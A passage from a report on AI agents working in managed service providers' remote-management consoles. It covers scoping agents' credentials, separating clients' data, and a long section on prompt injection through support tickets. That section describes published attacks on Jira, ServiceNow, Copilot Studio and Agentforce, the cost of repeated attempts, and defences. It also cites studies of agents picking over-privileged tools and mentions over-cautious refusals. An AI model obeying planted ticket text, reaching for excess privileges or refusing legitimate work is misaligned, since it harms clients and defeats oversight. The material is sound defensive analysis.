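| N-able MCP token | Those its creator can reach | Reading only, or everything its creator may do | Not stated | The user who created it |
| N-sight AI Connect key | Not stated; device lists cover one site at a time | 23 reading tools, or those plus 13 that make changes | Not stated | Not stated |
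| WatchGuard's N-central account | Not stated | Whatever the Default Administrator role permits | Not stated | The integration's own API-only account |
| NinjaOne's MCP server | Those the assigned role permits | Those the assigned role permits | Not stated | The outside agent, under the same kind of role as staff |
| Atera Robin | Not stated | A set list of actions and approved scripts | Not stated | The employee who makes the request |
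| GDAP agreement | One | Administrator roles the client approves | Up to two years | The provider's staff, under their own accounts |

Vendors fairly often describe limits on which clients and actions a credential covers, but none of the RMM products' published material describes a token that expires when a ticket closes.

### The printer request again

Suppose the receptionist's print spooler stops again and an agent handles the ticket. If the agent uses a broad token copied from a senior technician, it has far more access than it needs. A token made for the job would grant much less access.

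| | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | All 200 | The dental practice |
| Data | Every ticket, device record and document | This ticket and this computer's status |
| Actions | Any script | Restart the print spooler |
| Duration | Until someone revokes it | 15 minutes |
| On whose behalf | The technician who created it | The agent, for this ticket |

If all goes well, a broad token and a narrow one produce the same result. The agent restarts the print spooler, the receptionist prints her letters, and nobody has a reason to think about permissions, which is partly why broad tokens stay in use for so long.

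If the agent mistakenly picks another client's computer with almost the same name, the console accepts the broad token but rejects the narrow one. The narrow token also doesn't permit the agent to remove the printer's software altogether, should it wrongly decide to do so.

The narrow token also stops useful work. When a restart doesn't help and the computer needs a new driver, the agent has to ask for rights that the broad token would have given it, and at 9 p.m. there may be nobody to ask. After a few such failures, a provider that bought the agent for evening cover will be tempted to issue the broad token.

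No RMM product in the table is documented as offering the narrow token in full. A provider could get close by putting a small program between the agent and the console. The program would hold a wider key but let the agent only restart the spooler on the computer named in the ticket. The provider would have to protect the program, since its key still has the wider rights. Atera's list of approved scripts limits actions in a similar way.

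### Ways to narrow an agent's rights

#### A separate identity

When an agent uses a technician's login, the logs record its actions as the technician's, even though he may never have seen them. *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, advises giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, linked to the person or system that operates it. The provider can then switch off the agent without locking out the technician.

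The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts about the agent, such as a signature of its current code and model. The system would check these facts at every critical operation. If a vendor replaced the model overnight, the old identity would no longer match, and the provider would at least learn of the change before the agent performed another critical operation.

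Giving an agent its own account does not by itself limit its rights. WatchGuard's integration, for example, has a separate account with administrator rights.

#### One token for each client

With N-able MCP, a provider could limit an agent to one client at a time by creating a restricted user for each client and a token for each user. A provider with 200 clients would then have 200 tokens to store, replace and revoke. A busy firm may well keep them all in one file, which would give anyone who read it the same access as a single broad token.

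Separate tokens for each client are also awkward for legitimate work across clients, such as finding every computer that lacks an urgent patch. The provider can use one read-only token to search all clients and per-client tokens to make the repairs.

#### Read-only by default

Starting with a read-only token is the easiest precaution, and it is enough for many of the functions that vendors have documented. It prevents an agent from changing settings, but some of what the agent can still read is dangerous. For example, the N-central server in Glama's directory has a tool that retrieves the registration token for a client or site, a secret used to enrol computers. The passwords in a provider's documentation are just as sensitive.

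The set of tools can also grow after the provider has approved it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all AI applications automatically accept new tools that an MCP server adds. If an update adds a function that deletes records, the agent can use it without anyone's approval. A read-only credential guards against this better than a list of read-only tools, because the system behind the server would refuse the deletion.

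#### Short-lived rights for each task

A fixed set of rights is a poor fit for an agent whose tasks vary. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task requires two read-only tools, but a common kind of token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would be safer, but it would not let the assistant fix code if the user asked for that next.

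Under one proposal, an agent starts with a small baseline of rights and temporarily borrows more, within limits its owner has set. A separate program issues the credentials, so the model cannot simply grant itself more. Borrowing rights draws on a budget that refills over time. In the proposal's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9.

The cost also rises as the agent approaches a combination that it must never hold. One such combination is text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send data outside. If an agent's session already has a fraction φ of the forbidden combination, the issuing program multiplies the cost by

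> 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 for a session with one of the three properties and 3 for a session with two. The program rejects any request that would add the third. A session keeps its properties after the rights expire, because what the model read may still be in its context.

In the printer ticket, the session already has two of the rule's three properties, because the email came from outside and restarting the spooler changes the computer. The program would therefore block the same session from reading the router's password in the documentation store. But a technician looking up the printer's address can see that password, as happened in the first printer request. To use this rule, a provider would have to store addresses and passwords separately.

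Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the scheme and present its effectiveness as an open question. A person or a system also has to decide how much access each task needs. A system that derives rights from the wording of a request may misread it, and *Authorization Architectures* notes that a manipulated request could ask for more access than the user intended. If people decide instead, they may approve almost everything. One vendor found that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Some of those requests were surely reasonable, so the figure doesn't directly measure carelessness, but it gives little reason to expect users to scrutinize requests closely.

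#### Secrets the model never sees

A model can request an action without seeing the credential that authorises it, because the surrounding program adds the credential when it sends the request. N-able tells N-sight users to keep the API key out of the AI application's configuration and, on shared or managed machines, to fetch it from a password store when the server starts. Its sample settings for N-able MCP take the riskier approach of putting the token directly in the configuration file.

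NIST warns that people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs, where other programs can find them. An agent might also ask a person to type in a password, since MCP includes a way to request information from the user. The MCP standard warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

Hiding the key prevents the model from leaking it or reusing it elsewhere, but the agent can still use its tools to abuse every right the key grants. Hiding an administrator's key therefore adds little safety.

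### Keeping clients apart inside the AI layer

Even if a provider gives every client a separate token, the software that serves the agent can still mix their data. On 4 June 2025, for example, the project management company Asana found that its MCP server could show one organisation's data to users from another, and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025) reports that the cause was a bug, not an outside attack.

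The fault in Asana's MCP server could have exposed tasks, comments, project details and uploaded files. Asana estimated that it affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025). TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the exposure lasted about a month. Each user's own permissions restricted what the fault could reveal, so narrow permissions limited the exposure even when the separation between organisations failed. Public accounts describe what other users could have seen, but not what they actually viewed.

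A provider's agent could mix clients' data in several places. The model may still have one client's ticket in its context when it starts on another's, a saved memory may contain details from both, and a search index may cover every client's documentation. The agent could then include a note about a dental practice's router in its reply to an accounting firm, even if the console had correctly checked every request.

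Starting each ticket with an empty context removes the simplest way for one client's data to reach another. The provider also needs a separate memory and search index for each client, or shared ones with a reliable filter. It can test this separation by placing a harmless invented record in one client's documentation and asking the agent about it while it works for another. Passing the test would be encouraging, but it would not rule out a fault in a vendor's server like Asana's, where a customer could do little except turn off the connection.

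### What researchers have measured

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. Each of its 544 simulated tasks came with six tools that could all do the job, three with modest privileges and three with excessive ones. The modest tools failed at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Six of the eleven models used an excessive tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all the modest ones.

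Infrastructure tasks, which are the closest to an MSP's work, had some of the worst results. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose an excessive tool in 46.4% of them, compared with 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 7.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The provider's choice of model therefore matters a lot, and newer models may well choose better.

Errors made models more likely to pick excessive tools. GPT-5.2 picked one as its first choice in only 5 of the 544 tasks, but did so in another 13 after trying one modest tool and in 35 more after trying two. Temporary errors are normal in a provider's work, because laptops go offline and services restart. It is more reassuring that models were least likely to pick tools that affected more users or systems than necessary, though they more often chose tools that used administrator access or skipped a safety check.

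Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and added a short privilege label to each tool's description. The label reduced premature use of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. A label in the same format with irrelevant information did not have this effect.

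With most models, the one-line label on each tool mainly delayed the use of a more powerful tool until each weaker one had failed once. It worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without an overly powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. That is a worthwhile gain for such a small change, but nearly half the tasks were still either unfinished or completed with too much power, so the console itself has to block actions the agent should not take.

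*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. About 41% required no login and 29% used a fixed token or key. The remaining 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a person approve a program's access without giving it a password. The study tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each.

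Zhou and colleagues checked a random selection of the open servers and found that most appeared to be tests or demonstrations, so the 41% figure is not the share of servers that exposed real businesses. One server they checked, however, let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records. The 119 servers are also not a random sample, partly because the researchers had to leave out 316 with strict corporate access controls.

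The most common flaws involved dynamic client registration and were found in 96.6% of the tested servers. This feature lets an AI application register itself with a server without manual setup. N-able planned to add it to N-able MCP in the third quarter of 2026 so that technicians would not have to copy tokens by hand. The feature can be safe, but these results are a good reason to ask how a vendor has tested it.

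*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. These include servers protected by a fixed token, so the comparable figure in the larger study is about 70%, not the 41% that had no login. The two samples differ, and neither consists of RMM vendors' servers. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) also found that MCP applications often had excessive privileges. Together, the studies suggest that a provider should check the permissions of any community server before connecting it to a console.

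### Standards for agents' identities

In the February 2026 NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how an organisation can apply least privilege when it cannot fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also asked how an agent should prove that it acts on a particular person's behalf. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

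In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three colleagues. The agency plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples.

Some of the technical tools for limiting an agent's credentials already exist. Rich Authorization Requests extend OAuth so that a program can request permission for a specific action on a specific resource instead of a broad category of access. The Transaction Tokens specification is designed to carry the original permission through a chain of programs, so that an agent handing work to another agent passes on no more permission than the work requires. Proof of possession ties a token to the program that received it, which makes a stolen copy much less useful.

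Products have not caught up with these methods. The OpenID Foundation (2026), responding to a NIST request for information, described a gap between the detailed control people expect from identity systems and what organisations have installed. No single standard for agent identity had won formal approval by mid-2026, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*.

NIST's draft does not directly address how a managed service provider would show who authorised an agent's action. Its suggested examples are agents for office work, security and software development within an enterprise. A provider's agent works for one company inside the systems of 200 others, and may take requests from any of their employees. A log would therefore have to record the agent, the provider, the client and the person who made the request.

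### Jobs that need wide rights

Some work, such as managing urgent patches, requires an agent to have access to every client. If a provider has 200 clients, giving the agent a separate token for each one does not change what the whole system can do. The provider can still limit which actions each agent can take. A patching agent might be able to approve tested updates at all 200 clients but have no access to passwords, user accounts or scripts. A support agent could be allowed to take several kinds of action, but only at the client whose ticket it is handling.

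The patching agent could still approve a faulty update everywhere without exceeding its permissions. Staged rollouts and rate limits protect against that mistake better than a narrower credential does.

An agent with narrow permissions can still make harmful mistakes. If the provider lets its agent clear a stuck print queue as well as restart the spooler, the agent could delete 40 patient letters that a receptionist was waiting to print. The console would not block the request, because it would involve the right client, the right computer and an approved action.

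## How text in a support ticket can steer an agent

Anyone who can email a provider's support address can send text to the AI agent that reads its tickets. If the agent mistakes part of that text for an instruction, it acts with the provider's access rights rather than the sender's. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers used this weakness to make AI tools leak or change records in products from Atlassian, ServiceNow, Microsoft and Salesforce. There is no well-known public case of a real attack through a managed service provider's tickets. The newest models are much less likely to follow planted instructions than those of early 2026, but an attacker can send 100 tickets for almost nothing. Some providers' agents can also run commands as well as read records.

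### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that could write to a folder that also held the computer's billing records. A user who couldn't write to that folder told the compiler to put its output in the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

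Outsiders can write the tickets that a support agent has to read, and the agent holds rights that they lack. For example, the agent that reads an email from a receptionist at a dental practice may be able to run a command on an accounting firm's server, which she cannot do herself.

Programmers can often protect ordinary software by making it check the requester's rights before each operation. That is harder with a language model, which does not reliably separate its operator's instructions from a ticket's text. When the agent requests an action, it may be unclear whose words led to the request.

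Tickets are also a harder case than web pages. An agent summarising a web page can safely ignore every instruction on it, but to be useful, an agent handling tickets has to act on some of the requests in them. The text of a ticket cannot establish what its writer is entitled to request. For example, the agent has to restart a receptionist's print spooler when she asks, but refuse if the same email asks for another client's password.

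Criminals have long tricked human help desk staff into resetting passwords over the phone. But an agent may handle hundreds of tickets overnight, so a message that works on it once could work many times before morning.

### A ticket that returned internal data

Three researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated the problem on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's service desk (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2025). Atlassian's MCP server was new at the time (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*, 2025).

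In the demonstration, an outsider submitted a ticket containing planted instructions. A support engineer then processed the ticket with an AI model connected through Atlassian's MCP server. The model followed the instructions using the engineer's access rights, collected internal data, and wrote it back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The outsider never connected to the server, and the engineer did nothing unusual.

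Waizel and colleagues also outlined a longer, hypothetical attack. In it, an attacker uses a business partner's stolen email account to get the agent to spread a misleading link through the company's internal records, and the link puts malicious software on an employee's computer. They tested only the simpler version. The test proved that this kind of attack is possible but did not measure how often it would work. Cato sells a product that can block or flag an AI tool's attempts to create or edit records, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the danger. It presented the weakness as a general pattern rather than a fault specific to Atlassian.

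The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, and he described the Cato demonstration as a classic example (Willison, 2025). A ticketing agent nearly always has a way to send data out, because it replies to the person who opened the ticket. Atlassian warns customers who connect AI models to tools through MCP that the models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions".

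In August 2025, Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity showed that an attacker could use text arriving through a connection to Jira, a ticketing system, to take control of Cursor, the coding agent in the later PocketOS case (Snyk Labs, 2025). Coding agents can often run commands and reach stored credentials, so the harm can extend well beyond the ticketing system.

### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

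ServiceNow makes software that large organisations use for IT support. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets one agent find another and pass work to it. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested what would happen if the first agent read a hostile ticket.

Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read other people's. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise this user's ticket, which contained planted instructions, the agent recruited a second one that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's ticket. In other tests, Costello got the agents to send records out by email and to give a user the administrator role.

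The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on, because the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. Default settings also put agents in the same team and let them find each other, often without the customer realising it. Only the user who wrote the ticket was malicious. The first agent was an ordinary ServiceNow product performing its normal function, though TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* attributes the attack to "malicious low-privileged agents".

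ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". Customers therefore must reduce the risk themselves. AppOmni recommends having a person supervise any tool that changes records or sends email, and putting agents with different jobs in separate teams. Separate teams do not stop the first agent from following malicious instructions, but they limit which other agents it can pass tasks to.

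### Copilot Studio and Agentforce

Businesses use Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce to build their own agents. Researchers have found ways to plant instructions in both products through email or public web forms, and each company has had to fix more than one of these flaws.

In 2025, Zenity built a replica of a customer service agent that Microsoft had promoted as a flagship example and connected it to a Salesforce test system. An email to the agent made it send customer records back to the attacker. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that a single email contained dozens of records, that nobody had to click on anything, and that Microsoft issued a fix within two months. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the report "sobering", although its author is generally suspicious of security researchers' reports.

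CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that Microsoft confirmed Zenity's injection no longer worked, but that Zenity warned more than 3,500 public-facing agents remained open to similar injections. The security company Tenable ran a simpler test on a Copilot Studio travel agent loaded with invented data, and got it to reveal card details and cut the price of a holiday to $0. Tenable's researchers typed their requests directly to the agent instead of planting them in text for it to read, so the test is weaker evidence that a ticket can steer an agent. However, the agent did make a damaging change because nobody checked the booking.

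A second Copilot Studio flaw soon followed. Capsule Security reported to Microsoft on 24 November 2025 that text in a public form could make an agent leak data, and Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times (2026). Customers did not have to install anything. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record, appeared a week after the patch. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and lists it as not exploited.

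Claw Times also wrote that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. The account on longform.social suggests instead that the data left before the patch. In Capsule's tests, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the suspicious behaviour but the data still left, and Microsoft patched the flaw after Capsule disclosed it. If that is right, the warning system failed, rather than the patch.

Salesforce's Agentforce had a similar problem with web forms that collect potential customers' details. In 2025, Noma Security showed that text in such a form could later make an agent send customer data to an outside address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports a severity score of 9.4 for the flaw, called ForcedLeak. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September 2025, Salesforce had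 restricted the agents to a list of trusted web addresses. Salesforce had also regained control of an expired address that its systems still trusted.

Noma's Alon Tron told Dataconomy that the patches were effective but that getting an AI to recognise malicious text remained "a complicated issue". The following April, Capsule disclosed another attack on Agentforce that also began with a lead form. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) covers both this attack and the second Copilot Studio flaw. Salesforce fixed the scenario Capsule had described. More usefully, it also made agents ask for a person's confirmation by default before acting by email.

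### When the tools run commands at many clients

Most of these demonstrations ended with stolen or altered records at one organisation. An attack through a provider's tickets could do more harm, because the provider's tools can reach many organisations and, in some products, run commands with administrator rights. N-able's hosted MCP server, for example, can run scripts at every client that the technician's account covers. A misleading ticket from a dental practice could then affect an accounting firm that uses the same provider.

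A provider with 200 clients and 25 endpoints at each may also have about 5,000 people with a good reason to write to it. Some of their email accounts are better protected than others, and an attacker who steals one can write as a genuine employee. If the support address accepts mail from strangers, the attacker does not need a stolen account.

Read-only access reduces the danger of such an attack but does not eliminate it. An agent that cannot change anything in the console may still be able to read every client's records and reply to tickets, which is enough to send one client's data to another. In the Cato demonstration, the stolen data left through the ticket itself.

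With NinjaOne's Katana, a technician would have to approve the hostile script. Atera's Robin could act on a hostile request without a technician's approval, but it could take only the actions on its set list. The code that employees usually enter proves only that they have the right phone, and does not protect against text that Robin reads from another source while handling the request.

The lack of known attacks through MSP tickets is only weak evidence of safety, because attackers have had easier options, such as the unpatched N-central servers of 2026. Such an attack might also be hard to recognise. If the agent used a technician's token, the console's log would record a valid command from a valid account, and nobody would have reason to reread the old ticket containing the sentence that caused it.

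### How often attacks succeed

AI companies publish the results of their own pre-release safety tests in documents called system cards. How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that every attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test in February 2026, but that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the same model operated a computer through its screen. In May, according to VentureBeat, attackers took over a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's added safeguards and 0.5% with them.

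Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Opus 5 in July as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none of the attacks on its browser agent succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August results, which include results from tests with instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool output.

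| Model and date | Test | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding agent, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agent operating a computer screen | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser agent, each attempt | 31.5% without safeguards; 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
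| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's tests with instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% on average |

None of these tests used a provider's console or ticketing system. The chance of a real break-in depends on how many people attack and what the agent can do, so these rates don't measure it. The same model's rate can be 0% in one setting and 17.8% in another, so a provider cannot judge its own agent from the model's best published result.

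Anthropic found that none of the 129 scenarios it tested were vulnerable, but in a similar setting at a provider, the true share could still be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). It could be higher in a setting that Anthropic did not test.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in which an automated attacker typed instructions directly as the user, and on 3.77% of those in which the instructions were planted in outside material. A provider's agent may face both kinds of attack. An employee who chats with the agent is a direct user, while a ticket that the agent fetches with a tool is outside material. The vendor's choice of how to pass a message to the model could therefore affect how well the model resists malicious instructions in it.

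Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. So a model can be good at ignoring hostile instructions in a ticket and still obey a criminal who has taken over a technician's login.

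### How attempts add up

An attacker whose ticket fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

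| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Anthropic has reported that attackers who adapt their methods succeed about 1% of the time, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a "meaningful risk". If a better model cut that rate to 0.1%, an attacker would need ten times as many tickets for the same chance of success. The extra tickets would be a real obstacle for someone writing each one by hand, but a small one for someone generating them with a program.

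Real attempts are not independent, and the formula usually overstates how fast the chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attacks worked 4.7% of the time in Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

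The most likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all agents fall for 2% of attempts and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on one randomly chosen agent, the attacker's chance of success is 43%, compared with 63% if every agent fell for 1% of attempts. This helps a provider whose agent is resistant, but an attacker who does not care which provider he breaks into can try a few tickets at each and concentrate on the weak ones.

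Opus 5's attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts would rise to about 13% after 100 if the attempts were independent, and probably to somewhat less in practice. If a provider holds all mail from a sender after one suspicious ticket, the attacker needs a new address each time, and staff may notice a sudden run of odd tickets. Someone who emails a provider also may not find out what the agent did, so they may learn less from each failure than test attackers often do.

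### Defences and their costs

Researchers have defeated many published defences by designing attacks around the particular defence. A provider should therefore ask how a vendor tested its protection and whether the testers knew how it worked.

#### Training the model

Companies train models on examples of attacks to teach them to ignore such attacks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained by rewarding successful attacks. Training models against attacks seems to have helped a great deal. In the browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. These models also differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole improvement.

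An agent that is too cautious may refuse legitimate requests for passwords, remote sessions and new accounts, which are common in tickets. Attack rates don't measure these refusals. A provider could measure them by giving the agent a few hundred old, harmless tickets and counting how many it wrongly refuses.

#### Filtering the input

A filter checks text before the model reads it, or checks the model's request before a program carries it out. Microsoft uses a filter called Prompt Shields and a method called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can more easily tell it from instructions. In Anthropic's tests, added safeguards of this general kind cut the browser agent's attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, but cut the screen-operating agent's rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

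A provider that connects a model to its own tools should check whether it gets these safeguards. Some are part of the AI company's products, such as its browser agent, and may not come with the model.

Filters also stop harmless messages. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 tickets a month, one of them hostile, and its filter catches 90% of hostile tickets but wrongly holds 1% of the rest. It will hold about 11 tickets in a typical month, ten of them harmless. Reviewing these adds little work for staff in the daytime, but a client locked out on a Saturday night may have to wait until Monday if the filter holds their ticket.

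Anthropic acknowledged such errors in the separate filters that stop people from using Opus 5.5 for hacking, and chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked to reduce the errors. A provider may run into those filters more often than most customers, since ordinary security work can resemble an attack. When a filter blocks Claude Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead, so the model that finishes a ticket may not be the one the provider chose. Anthropic included this switch in its injection tests.

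#### Separating reading from acting

A stronger approach is to keep the model that reads untrusted text away from the tools. When the receptionist's email arrives, one model with no tools could fill in a short form with the client, the computer and a problem type from a fixed list. An ordinary program would check that the computer belongs to that client. A second model, which never sees the email, would then decide what to do. Planted text could still make the first model choose the wrong problem type, but no new instruction could reach the second.

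This protection is weaker if the form has a comments box, because the planted text can pass through it to the second model. Without the box, the second model doesn't get details a technician would want, such as the receptionist's remark that the printer's lights are off.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested one design of this kind, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, another extracts information from outside material without access to tools, and a program tracks where each piece of data came from. Agents using CaMeL completed 77% of the test's tasks with guarantees against the attacks the design covers, while an undefended system completed 84%. That is a small loss for a guarantee, but the test assumed that the user could be trusted, and in a provider's ticketing system the person making the request may be the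 attacker.

Microsoft's FIDES uses a related method called information flow control. A program labels data as trusted or untrusted and blocks certain actions that depend on untrusted data. A strict version would stop much of a support agent's work, since even the name of the broken computer usually comes from the ticket. The provider would have to decide which facts in the ticket can be verified by a program and then treated as trusted.

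#### Fixed lists of actions

A fixed list of permitted actions blocks every other action, but an attacker can still make the agent take the ones on the list. Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses works this way. In a notice that The Hacker News (2025) quoted, Salesforce called the list an extra control for use "after a successful prompt injection", so the company was planning for some attacks to get past the model.

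Someone has to maintain the list, as Salesforce's expired address showed. The most useful actions can also be dangerous. Password resets probably save a provider more evening calls than anything else on Robin's list, but someone trying to take over an account would want a reset too. A short list is safer but leaves more work for technicians, because every request outside it waits for one of them. A token that covers only one client also limits the damage.

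#### Approval of changes

AppOmni found that its attacks on ServiceNow worked only when tools ran without supervision. It expects human approval to reduce the risk "drastically", but it did not measure how often people would catch a bad request. In the worst case, technicians would approve hostile requests as often as users of one coding agent approved permission prompts in general, which was 93% of the time. Approval would then reduce a 1% attack success rate only to 0.93%. Technicians would surely reject an obviously strange command more often, but a skilled attacker would try to make the command look ordinary.

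The approval screen should show the technician the exact command, the client and computer it will affect, and the original ticket. The agent's explanation alone is not enough, because a hostile ticket may have influenced both the explanation and the proposed action. Requiring approval also removes much of the benefit of using an agent for evening cover, because someone has to be awake to give it.

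#### Combining them

Several imperfect defences can work well together. If a model follows 1% of hostile tickets, a filter stops 90% of those and a technician catches half of the remainder, the attack success rate falls to 0.05%. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts drops from 63% to about 5%. The benefit will probably be smaller in practice, because text that steers the model may also get past a filter built on a similar model, and a technician may check less carefully if he thinks the filter has already checked the ticket.

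### A problem to fix or to contain

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) attributes a similar view to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Programmers can often separate instructions from data completely in older kinds of software, but they can only make a language model less likely to confuse the two. An attacker may still find wording that nobody tried in training.

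The results for Opus 5 are the best evidence against this pessimism. A fall from 31.5% to zero within two months, even if partly due to added safeguards, suggests that attacks on some kinds of agent could succeed too rarely for most criminals to bother with them. This is not guaranteed, and a provider whose agent can run commands at 200 clients has more to lose than someone whose browser agent books flights.

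People who think design can contain the problem assume that a hostile ticket will sometimes succeed, so they limit what the agent handling it can do. This is compatible with OpenAI's view, which is about the model, not the system around it. Containment is the more convincing approach for providers, because a console that restricts the agent to one client will reject commands for any other, whatever the ticket contains.

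Even with containment, a hostile ticket could make the agent close an urgent request, give an employee bad advice or restart a computer at the wrong time, all within its permissions. A provider can usually repair those mistakes one client at a time. It has much less room for error with tasks that require both text from outsiders and broad permissions, such as reading clients' reports of a faulty update and removing that update everywhere. Such tasks could be divided so that an agent collects the reports and a technician decides whether to remove the update.

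## Whether small firms can watch what agents do

Most small firms cannot watch what an AI agent does on their computers, and a provider that checked every action could lose much of the time the agent saves. Clients tend to notice a bad action only when something stops working. Providers can check the console's log, but many already complain of too many alerts, and small ones rarely have anyone on duty at night. Monitoring services and AI systems that supervise agents can help, although nearly all the evidence for them comes from the companies that sell them.

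### Who would notice

If an agent deletes a dental practice's appointment book, the receptionist will phone the provider within minutes. If it turns off the antivirus program on her computer, or sends a patient's letter to another client, she will see nothing unusual. The practice may never find out, or may find out only months later, after an attack or a complaint.

Few clients have anyone who could investigate further, because the person responsible for cyber security at a very small firm is rarely an IT specialist. The log of the agent's commands is also in the provider's console, which clients don't normally use.

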